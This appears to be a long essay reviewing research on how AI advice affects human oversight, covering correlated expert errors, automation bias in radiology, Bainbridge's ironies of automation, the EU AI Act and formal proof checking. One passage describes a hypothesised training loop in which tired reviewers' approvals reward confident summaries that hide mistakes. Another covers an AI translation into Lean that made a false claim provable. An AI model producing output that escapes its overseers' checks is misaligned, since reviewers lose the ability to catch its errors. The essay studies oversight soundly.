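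Relying on the same AI may weaken oversight even when the AI is more accurate than the experts, since it often takes only one person to raise the alarm. If five experts are each right 80 per cent of the time and judge independently, all five are wrong in about one case in 3,000. If they all copy an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time, all five are wrong in one case in 100.

Experts' judgments are never fully independent, because experts learn from the same textbooks and find the same cases hard. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), majority voting works well only if each person does better than chance and their errors are not highly correlated. The question is therefore whether AI makes experts' errors more correlated than they already were.

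### How often people follow the advice

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, studied "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know that an AI does not. They built a mathematical model, ran experiments on people who received AI advice, and used the results to simulate group decisions. Advice made individuals more accurate, but their answers became more alike and they had less unique knowledge to contribute. In the simulations, groups with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it. However, the simulations only combined people's answers, so members couldn't discuss them and point out what others had missed.

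The researchers' remedy is to personalise the advice. In *Smarts, Artificial and Human*, published in Discovery at Carlson, team member Alok Gupta describes a system that would observe how someone makes decisions and adjust how much it advises them. Fügener and colleagues report that such measures work well for individuals and groups.

The harm to a group depends on how often its members follow the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. When the AI disagreed with someone, the person switched to its answer only 34 per cent of the time if the AI was right and 20 per cent of the time if it was wrong.

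The table applies these rates to the five experts and compares the results with those for heavier reliance on the AI. The calculation assumes the experts' own judgements are independent of one another and of the AI's.

| How the experts use the AI | Each expert right | Majority right | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't use it | 80.0% | 94.2% | 0.03% |
| They switch at the rates Berger and colleagues found | 83.4% | 94.6% | 0.09% |
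| Each follows it in a random half of cases | 82.5% | 89.0% | 1.2% |
| All follow it every time | 85.0% | 85.0% | 15% |

At the measured rates, the majority does slightly better than it would without AI, although all five are wrong together about three times as often. The group does much worse only when its members follow the AI often and without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. That may become more common, because the AI in these datasets was right only 77 per cent of the time and people have more reason to follow a more accurate one.

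### Trainees whose errors became less alike

AI advice can also make people's errors less similar. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital, where 576 medical trainees learned to tell malignant from benign lung nodules on CT scans. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 test scans. The researchers combined the trainees' answers into three-person majority votes.

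In the first experiment, trainees without AI were right 67.8 per cent of the time individually and 70.5 per cent by majority vote. If their errors had been independent, the majorities would have been right 75.6 per cent of the time, so voting gave them about a third of the gain possible with independent errors. Trainees who had AI advice during the test were right 75.5 per cent of the time individually and 82.6 per cent by majority vote, and voting gave them about three quarters of the possible gain.

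Trainees who received AI advice overruled it about two thirds of the time when it was wrong. The advice also seems to have corrected mistakes that many beginners were already making. This may explain why the result differs from the simulations by Fügener and colleagues, since trainees who had just attended the same one-hour lecture had little unique knowledge to lose. The hospital offered prizes for the best performers, which gave trainees a reason to think about each scan. The AI was wrong on only five scans, so the result could depend heavily on which ones.

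The second experiment tested what happens after the AI is taken away. One group of trainees used it for the first 15 scans and worked without it on the other 15. On those later scans, their majority answers were right 93.2 per cent of the time, compared with 82.1 per cent for trainees who had never had AI, and their errors were still less alike. But the unaided scans came straight after the aided ones, so the experiment can't show what happens over months or years.

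The effect also depended on when trainees saw the AI's output. Some saw it only in a 25-minute workshop before the test. They became more accurate than trainees without AI, but their errors were slightly more alike. In the first experiment, shared errors lowered the accuracy of their majority votes by 6.4 percentage points, compared with 5.1 points for trainees without AI. In the second, the reductions were 5.8 and 5.2 points. One possible reason is that everyone in the workshop saw the same ten examples, while trainees who got advice during the test could compare it with their own attempts.

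### Errors that people and AI share without copying

One way to keep people independent is to hide the AI's answer until they have given theirs. If the AI replaced one of the five experts in the example and the other four voted without seeing its answer, the majority would be right 95 per cent of the time, as long as the AI's errors were independent of theirs.

Berger and colleagues tested a similar arrangement by recombining decisions from their ten datasets. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It also takes more human work, since between 22 and 49 per cent of cases needed a second person, depending on the dataset.

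However, when the AI was wrong, the arrangement produced the right answer about 12 percentage points less often than people who had received advice. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person sided with the first only 47 per cent of the time, even though the AI had not influenced either of them. Evidently, cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. The arrangement did better overall because the AI was usually right, and a second person was more likely to confirm its correct answer than an advised person was to switch to it.

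An organisation that compares the two arrangements only on average accuracy would choose separate judgements. If its main concern is the AI's rare mistakes, it should also measure how each arrangement performs on just the cases the AI gets wrong.

Human and AI errors still differ enough that combining their judgments helps. Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* summarises a study in which mixed groups of human experts and AI systems diagnosed patients more accurately than groups of only humans or only AI systems.

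### Does it help to consult several models?

A lawyer who checks one model's answer against two others may learn little from the comparison. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. Spiro compares this with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that asking all three models is only marginally more informative than asking one.

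That comparison probably exaggerates the problem. Spiro calculates an error by taking the forecast probability and subtracting 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, because both would get the same error on each question. A fairer test would apply the same calculation to individual people answering the same questions. The models are also old now. But all three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so consulting all of them would not have removed that bias.

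Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' biases, using 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the answers the models later gave, but this could be because both moved towards the truth. The test was too small to rule out a modest influence. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

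Before ChatGPT, the crowd's errors already varied by subject in a pattern similar to the models' errors. With only five subject areas, this is weak evidence, but it fits with models having learned some of their biases from people. If so, an expert who has never used a model might still share its errors.

Consulting several models may help when they do disagree. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made predictions about income, reoffending and dating. Advice from three AIs usually made them more accurate. Advice from five did not help when the AIs were almost evenly split, perhaps because people could not tell which side to believe.

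### Similar stories and metaphors

Much of the evidence on whether AI makes people's work more alike concerns writing. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment in which some writers received story ideas from a language model. The final data covered 293 short stories and 600 evaluators. The AI ideas made individual stories more creative but also made the stories more alike.

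*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar AI models' answers are. The researchers put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored the similarity between answers, up to a maximum of 1. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's 50 answers to the same request had an average score above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

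Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores are easy to misread. For the same request, one answer might compare time to a river and another might compare it to a thief. These are different ideas, but such pairs typically score about 0.7 because both answers are short metaphors about time. Between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61 per cent of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Models therefore do repeat ideas, but less than the raw scores suggest.

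It is also unclear whether people would be more original. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so a model that uses it may only be reflecting what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but abandoned them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

Changing the request can restore some variety. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors on 12 topics, sometimes telling them to write as a poet known for startling imagery or to avoid what most models would say. With these instructions, the share of answers using the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent, among answers that could be sorted by idea. But the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase, and more answers could not be sorted. The models seem to have used their less common ideas more often without producing many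 new ones.

The studies of stories and metaphors did not measure error, because they used open questions with no single right answer. A lawyer might ask a model an equally open question, such as what could go wrong with a deal. If most lawyers receive the same five risks, they may all fail to check for a sixth. The studies make this more plausible, but they did not test whether people who receive similar lists overlook the same problems.

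### Uniformity before AI

Textbooks, examinations and guidelines made professions more uniform long before AI, often to good effect. Hygiene rules, such as cutting the umbilical cord with a clean blade, made practice more alike and reduced infant deaths, and a profession doesn't need a variety of views on such rules.

But guidelines have an advantage over a model as a source of common practice, because critics can read them and see what they leave out. A model's habits become visible only when someone compares many of its answers, as Jiang and colleagues did. Unlike a guideline, which is the same for every reader, a model can respond to the facts of a particular case.

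AI can also add variety by spreading rare knowledge. A doctor in a small clinic who has never met a syphilis specialist could learn from a model about a clue like the eye tremor that revealed early syphilis. The clinic would then have two ways of assessing the patient, as long as the doctor kept using their own.

### Knowledge the training data lacks

Local knowledge seems especially vulnerable, because much of it is what Fügener and colleagues call unique human knowledge. If people defer to a model, they lose most where they have knowledge the model lacks. But once everyone has the same general advice, a lawyer who knows the habits of one local court has something extra to sell, and so a reason to keep learning them.

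A model may fail to provide local knowledge for two reasons. Sometimes nobody wrote the knowledge down, as with Mat Isa's method of using black ants to protect a mango tree, so rewording the prompt won't produce it. In other cases the knowledge is in the training data, but more common knowledge greatly outnumbers it. For example, of the 750 answers about time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, 80 per cent mentioned a river, while 23 other metaphors each appeared in fewer than seven answers. Someone who already knows about a local exception can ask for it, but a newcomer may accept the usual answer. Shiiku (2025) similarly warns that biases built into generative models can reduce cultural diversity across the world.

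Experiments like the one with CT scans are a poor guide to this danger. Every trainee saw the same images, and none had met the patients, so nobody had local knowledge that the AI could displace.

The earth ridges that worsened erosion in Malawi's Shire Valley are a closer example, although AI played no part. If every farmer in such a valley now followed a model's standard advice, they could all make the same mistake in the same season, with no neighbouring field where they could see another method working better. But researchers have since published what went wrong with the ridges, so a farmer who knows to mention sandy soil might get better advice from a model than the colonial officers gave.

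Majority voting would not protect local knowledge, even if the voters were independent. If one adviser out of five knows the soil and the other four know only the standard method, the four will outvote the one who is right. A group that wants to use local knowledge has to ask members for their reasons before counting their votes, and let a lone objector delay the decision while someone checks the soil.

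## How much skill does a person need to catch an AI's mistakes?

A lone objector can protect a group only if they notice that something is wrong and persuade the others to wait. Gaube and colleagues model oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. Each step requires different knowledge, as the example of the lawyer and the missing clause shows.

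| Step | What the lawyer does | What this takes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Senses that the contract is thin | A feel for what contracts of this kind contain |
| Diagnose | Works out that nothing covers a competitor buying the supplier, and what that could cost | Contract law and facts about the client's business |
| Decide | Adds a clause, asks the client or lets it go | Judgement about what the other side will accept |
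| Intervene | Rewrites the draft or holds up the signing | Drafting skill and the authority to delay |

Other people can help with the last three steps. Once the lawyer says something seems to be missing, a colleague can look up the law and a partner can decide whether to delay. But nobody can help until someone notices the problem, and noticing is the step that depends most on tacit knowledge.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for cues, which must be available and which the overseer must detect and interpret correctly. A payment date in the wrong year is visible on the page, so a careful reader with no legal training might catch it. A missing clause leaves no cue on the page, so a lawyer has to compare the draft with their own idea of what it should contain. The skill needed to catch a mistake therefore ranges from almost none to about as much as doing the work requires.

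Developers who look at an AI's results in bulk may notice what the lawyer misses. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from real-time oversight of single outputs. A developer who knows no contract law could see that half as many drafts now include a clause on changes of ownership, but only if someone had already known that the clause was worth counting.

### Why automation makes the remaining work harder

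Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why people who supervise a machine may need more skill than people who do the work themselves. The paper is mainly about industrial plants run from control rooms, with some examples from aircraft. Engineers automate such plants partly because they think operators are unreliable. But they still rely on operators to do the tasks they can't work out how to automate, to watch the automatic system, and to take over when it fails.

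Taking over a process from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator moves the process to a new level smoothly, with a few adjustments. A beginner overshoots, and the output swings above and below the target. Because this skill fades without use, an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. If the output starts to swing, they can't easily tell whether the plant has a fault or they misjudged their last adjustment. They are also taking over because something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal running.

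Operators also need to understand the process well enough to invent responses to new situations. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they develop this kind of understanding only by using it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace that experience. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of the time, and Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have.

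Even an operator who has kept all of this skill may be unprepared. Operators who ran plants manually sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over hasn't had that time and must act on very little information.

Monitoring is no easier, because even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display that rarely changes for more than about half an hour. Engineers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

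The most serious difficulty is that engineers install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, who must then check its work. If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the same human judgement that the engineers considered inadequate.

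That conclusion is too strong for much of the work that AI now does. A chemical process keeps changing while the operator thinks, but a lawyer can spend an afternoon checking a draft contract. Bainbridge accepted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't short of time. People can also sometimes recognise a bad result without repeating the reasoning behind it. The points about practice are harder to dismiss, because extra time doesn't help a lawyer who no longer knows what to look for.

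Bainbridge advised designers to make automatic systems fail obviously, because a system that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. Language models often fail less obviously, since a draft with a serious gap can read as smoothly as a sound one. Bainbridge also advised that if people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a pace people can follow, even if this is less efficient. The most successful systems rarely need human help, but Bainbridge concluded that they may require the most spending on operator training.

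### What changes when the machine is an AI agent

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* summarizes this argument as "oversight degrades the overseer" and adds two problems that Bainbridge's operators did not have. One is that an agent produces plans, actions and results faster than its user can review them, and it may keep stopping to ask for permission. Users get tired of this and start approving requests without reading them closely. The other is that experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will follow its plan or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

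The other problem is a feedback loop. Developers commonly use human feedback to train models, and they often judge agents by how users respond. A tired reviewer may approve a confident summary that an alert one would question. If developers count that approval as success, training will favour confident summaries, which make the next mistake harder to catch. Bainbridge's plants had no such loop, because operators' inattention didn't make the machinery look healthier than it was.

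This position paper presents the loop as a possibility that nobody has yet measured. It also groups together fatigue and loss of skill, which need different remedies. A night's rest may be enough for a reviewer who is tired after approving two hundred requests, but it won't bring back a skill that has faded over several years.

The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine's user only has to evaluate a page, while an agent's user has to authorise actions and keep track of a plan as it unfolds. This is a good answer for an agent that moves money or deletes files, but a weaker one for an agent that writes a report and then waits.

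Gaube and colleagues describe the same dilemma, that using AI may undermine the expertise needed to oversee it, and they call for deliberate investment in maintaining people's skills. They think overseers also increasingly need to know how models behave and go wrong. When several AI systems interact, they add, real-time human oversight may not be feasible, and developers would then have to limit what the systems can do before anyone uses them.

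### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can test how well people catch an AI's mistakes by deliberately giving them wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an influential early example, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists thought was from a new AI product but the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

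Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues ran a similar test with a language model in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026). They had ChatGPT-4 Turbo write 15 fictional breast-imaging cases, which two radiologists checked. Twenty trainee radiologists then read the cases, each with either a sound estimate of the cancer risk or a deliberately wrong one, and recommended what to do next. Half were in their first three years of training. The others were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a placement in breast imaging.

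In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked each of 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm.

| Study | Comparison | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Correct ratings with right advice, then with wrong advice | 79.7% → 19.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
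| Written breast cases | Correct recommendations with right advice, then with wrong advice | 77.3% → 45.3% | 90.7% → 89.3% |
| Brain scans | Scans with a false alarm that readers rated as normal, without AI and then with it | 63.3% → 23.3% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

In all three studies, wrong advice misled the least experienced people most. The two breast-imaging studies exaggerate the harm because they compare wrong advice with right advice instead of with no advice, and beginners may have done well with right advice partly by copying it. But the brain-scan study compared readers with their own unaided work, and its beginners still did much worse with wrong advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also cites a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 healthcare professionals less accurate than they were without any.

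The more advanced trainees typically rated their confidence in the AI's sound estimates 5 out of 5 and in its wrong ones 1, while the newer trainees gave 4 and 3. Some of the newer trainees may have sensed a problem without being sure enough to overrule the AI. When the AI understated the risk in a case of cancer, the newer trainees recommended the right next step only 48 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent when its estimate was sound.

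These trainees also had an easier task than a radiologist at work. They read written descriptions of the images, so someone had already noticed whatever was there. The wrong estimates were also at least 33 percentage points away from the sound ones. The study is therefore better evidence about diagnosing and deciding than about noticing.

### Where experience stops protecting people

The very experienced radiologists in the mammography study got more than half of their ratings wrong when the advice was wrong. The very experienced readers of brain scans were not misled at all, but there were only three of them. The type of error might explain some of the difference. A false alarm points to a particular blood vessel, which an expert can examine and recognize as harmless. A wrong rating for a whole mammogram doesn't show the expert where to look. The missing clause is harder still to catch,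 since nothing in the AI's draft draws attention to it.

Users' trust in the tool may also matter. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, the tool began with ten correct suggestions, while real tools often build up a much longer record of being right. But the study's tool then gave wrong advice in 30 per cent of cases, so its users had more chances than most to learn to doubt it.

People who know about AI's weaknesses can still be misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which doctors trained in AI could choose whether to consult a language model's advice. The advice contained errors for one group and none for the other. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, diagnostic accuracy was 84.9 per cent in the group given error-free advice and about 14 percentage points lower in the group given advice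 with errors. The newsletter attributes this gap to "AI exposure", but both groups had AI advice, so the gap shows the effect of the errors. The trial does not show that the training was useless, because untrained doctors might have done even worse.

Experts also lose some of their ability to catch an AI's mistakes when they work outside their own field. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* gives the example of an experienced programmer who uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, and that the AI's explanations don't reliably help. They can even make people trust a wrong answer more.

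How much people defer to AI varies widely between studies. The beginners in the Chinese lung-scan experiment, who were competing for prizes, usually overruled the AI when it was wrong. This suggests that motivation can make up for some lack of experience.

All of these studies compare people at different stages of their careers, and those who stay in a specialty may have been better at it from the start. A larger problem is that experience has usually meant years of doing the work. A radiologist who spends the next ten years approving AI reports may not gain the protection that ten years of reading scans gave earlier radiologists. If Bainbridge was right about practice, today's experienced reviewers are a poor guide to how well their successors will catch mistakes.

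### How better AI could let more errors through

If reviewers lose skill, more errors could get past them even as AI improves. Suppose an AI makes 40 errors in every thousand contracts and the reviewing lawyer catches 80 per cent of them, so 8 reach clients. A few years later, the AI makes only 20 errors per thousand, but the lawyer is out of practice and catches 50 per cent, so 10 reach clients.

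The firm might think things have improved a great deal, because it knows of 10 errors, down from 32. It may not discover the other 10 until there is a dispute.

Whether clients end up better off depends on how quickly the AI's error rate and the lawyer's catch rate fall. If the AI makes 20 errors per thousand, clients are better off than before as long as the lawyer catches more than 60 per cent. In the Polish colonoscopy study, detection fell by about a fifth in relative terms. A fall of that size would take the lawyer's catch rate from 80 to about 63 per cent, and slightly fewer errors would get through than at the start. If the AI made fewer than 8 errors per thousand, clients would be better off even if the lawyer caught none.

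A falling catch rate also doesn't prove the lawyer has lost skill, because the remaining errors may be harder to spot. Suppose 25 of the original 40 errors were obvious, and the lawyer caught all of them and 7 of the 15 subtle ones. If the new AI avoids 20 of the obvious errors, a lawyer whose skill hasn't changed will catch 12 of the remaining 20, or 60 per cent, and miss the same 8 as before. In this version of the example, only the further drop from 60 to 50 per cent comes from lost skill or attention.

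A firm could separate the two causes by planting errors in some drafts and counting how many the lawyer finds. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends this as one way to monitor oversight. If the planted errors are equally difficult each year, a lower score means the lawyer has changed. But the firm can only plant errors that somebody has thought of, and it would need to remove them before sending out the contract.

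The total number of uncaught errors also depends on how many contracts the firm produces. If cheap drafting leads it to produce 3,000 contracts instead of 1,000, a rate of 10 uncaught errors per thousand leaves 30 errors in total.

### From doing the work to reviewing it

Programmers who use AI agents are already moving from writing code to reviewing it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* quotes a complaint that users must "babysit the outputs" and cites research in which developers had become so distant from the code they reviewed that they struggled to fix even simple problems. These accounts show what the new role can be like, but not how many programmers have moved into it or how quickly.

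If agents let an engineer produce ten times as much code, the engineer can't review all of it with the same care. Tests and other software must do some of the checking, or people must check less carefully. A company can also start using agents far faster than it can train a senior engineer. Most of the first people to review AI-written code had learned to program without AI, much as former manual operators monitored the automated plants that Bainbridge described.

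Science could change in a similar way. If AI saves researchers time on reading and writing and suggests hypotheses faster than they can test them, testing and checking will become the bottleneck.

This may be less of a threat to skill than the change in programming. A scientist who spends the saved hours on experiments is still doing practical work, and an experiment can show that an AI-generated hypothesis is wrong even if the scientist finds it convincing. But a laboratory with more ideas than it can test has to choose among them, and choosing well takes the kind of judgement that Collins and Thorne think scientists learn by talking to one another.

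### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A law firm's drafting tool would probably not qualify, but many medical and hiring systems do. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page places the main duty on the provider, the company that supplies the system. The provider must design it so that the people assigned to oversee it can:

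- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The rules are stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must confirm it separately, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

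These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

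Article 26 requires overseers to be competent, though neither it nor Article 14 explicitly requires anyone to maintain overseers' skill. A court could read the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page as imposing a continuing duty, so that an employer would break the law by keeping someone in the role after they had lost their competence. But the article doesn't say how or how often to test competence, or how much unaided practice an overseer needs.

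The Act also has a rule on AI literacy, which the 2026 regulation weakened. Employers previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge. Either version would do little for a radiologist's ability to read a scan without help.

Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between AI providers and the organisations that use their systems. Providers must make awareness of the bias possible, but they can't easily know whether a particular hospital's reviewers are tired, rushed or out of practice. The hospital can find out, and it also decides how many scans each radiologist has to approve in a day. Awareness is also a weak remedy, since the doctors in the language-model trial had training in AI and errors in the model's advice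 still misled them.

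## Can machine checking take the place of human expertise?

The AI Act relies on people to catch an AI's mistakes. If machines could catch them more reliably, hospitals and law firms could let the old skills fade with little regret.

Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Trying the primes in order, a person needs 29 attempts to find two whole numbers that multiply to 13,843. Anyone given the answer, 109 and 127, can confirm it on a calculator.

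Experts also validate work they could not have done themselves. Mathematicians failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for over 350 years, until Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. As Anthropic recounts in a post on the theorem, a reviewer's question two months into the checking exposed a critical gap, and Wiles spent a year trying to fix it before succeeding with an approach he had earlier discarded. The reviewers had not proved the theorem themselves, but they knew enough mathematics to ask the right question. Checking the proof took less skill than producing it, but far more than most people have.

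### What a proof checker guarantees

A formal proof lets people do without such reviewers when they only want to know whether an argument is valid. The author writes out every step, however obvious, in a language such as Lean or Rocq. A small program called the kernel then checks whether each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

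The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so an unreliable author does little harm. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models, because the checker rejects any nonsense a model invents and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code.

AI has also greatly reduced the work of writing formal proofs. In 2024 mathematicians began a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which they expected to take years. Anthropic's model Claude completed a formal proof in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from a researcher. The proof has 13 million lines, far more than a person could review. After the kernel had checked it, a second program compared the theorem's statement with the one in Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean mathematics.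 This comparison was necessary because the kernel would also have accepted a valid proof of a different theorem.

### What Anthropic and Theorem proved about 123 libraries

Programmers often test software by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. But a fuzz test covers only the inputs it tries. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem turned existing fuzz tests into statements about every input up to a set size, and had Claude prove them for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such work has historically taken years of expert effort. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

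Each proof covers less than the phrase "verified software" suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs built from the libraries and establish that each one will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs assume a simplified model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V chip, a fixed amount of memory and a program that does one thing at a time. The libraries may still have other bugs. For example, a library that adds up an invoice wrongly but finishes normally could satisfy the property.

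Even so, memory errors are among the bugs that attackers exploit. For the narrow task of ruling them out, machine checking is better than human vigilance because it doesn't depend on anyone staying alert.

### Someone has to choose the property

Anthropic and Theorem could start from existing tests, and the requirement that a program not crash is easy to state. Most of what people want from software is harder to state. Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that someone must supply a property before anyone can verify it, and that a given tool may have no way to express it.

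AI can write the property too, but the kernel can't check whether it is the right one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a test in which an AI system had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. But the AI's translation specified that x was a natural number, and no natural number makes 3^x equal 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A person who knows school algebra could find the mistake, but only by reading that line and knowing what it was supposed to mean.

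Such failures are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5 per cent of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics passed Lean's technical checks, but only 60.5 per cent were faithful. In another test, researchers asked Claude to model how a program called Etcd applies a standard method for keeping computers in agreement. The result passed every check, but it was essentially the description in the method's original research paper and contained little local knowledge of Etcd. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, so they have an interest in stressing how hard specification is, but their figures come from other people's studies.

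The part that people must check can be small compared with the proof. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves. People guided the writing of the specifications. An expert who wants to trust the result has to read those 26,000 lines, about one for every 250 lines of proof.

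This saves a lot of work, but the remaining lines need someone who understands both cryptography and processors. That person must also notice if the specification leaves out a property that users need, which is as hard as noticing the lawyer's missing clause.

Keles (2026) adds in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that even famous verified programs turned out to have bugs despite extensive expert review. Keles also doubts that a single notion of correctness exists for the parts of software closest to users, such as the interface. Contracts have the same difficulty. A machine could prove that every defined term in a contract has a definition, but "protects the client" is much harder to turn into a formula.

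### A conference that tests whether authors understand their papers

Theoretical computer scientists have begun to ask for more than correct results. STOC, one of their leading conferences, adopted experimental rules for 2027 because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers worry that people who write papers this way could not answer basic questions about their work or suggest what to study next.

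STOC allows each author to submit at most five papers, under their own name, and makes every submission public. Every listed author must be human and take responsibility for the paper. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but the organisers expect reviewers to evaluate the work themselves.

The most unusual rule, in STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, requires a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author appears on screen and explains the paper. Reviewers may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

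Before AI, someone who had written a correct proof of a hard theorem almost certainly understood it, so a conference had little need to test for understanding separately. The video is a sensible but limited test, because authors may use AI to prepare the talk and reviewers don't have to watch it. Explaining a finished proof is also a different skill from noticing a gap in a new one.

Despite the limit on submissions, STOC lists 1,665 papers for 2027, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. There might have been even more without the limit, but reviewers with twice as many papers to read will find it harder to manage without AI.

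### AI systems that check other AI systems

Most work has no formal statement to prove, so the main alternative to a human checker is another AI model that looks for faults. Such a critic can help because confirming a problem is easier than noticing it. If the critic flags that nothing in a contract covers a competitor buying the supplier, a lawyer can confirm this in a few minutes. But if the critic finds nothing wrong, the lawyer can't confirm that without knowing what the contract should contain.

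Software security provides a large test of machine checking. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model reported 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Experts, mostly from independent security firms, carefully assessed 1,752 of these. Anthropic reports that 90.6 per cent were real flaws, but the experts confirmed only 62.4 per cent as high or critical, so the model often overstated severity. These figures don't measure how many flaws the model missed, and it was specialists who confirmed its reports.

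AI critics can also find some mistakes that resemble the missing clause. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns bugs in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the kind of failure that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. Language models, like people, can therefore notice when some unwritten rules are broken.

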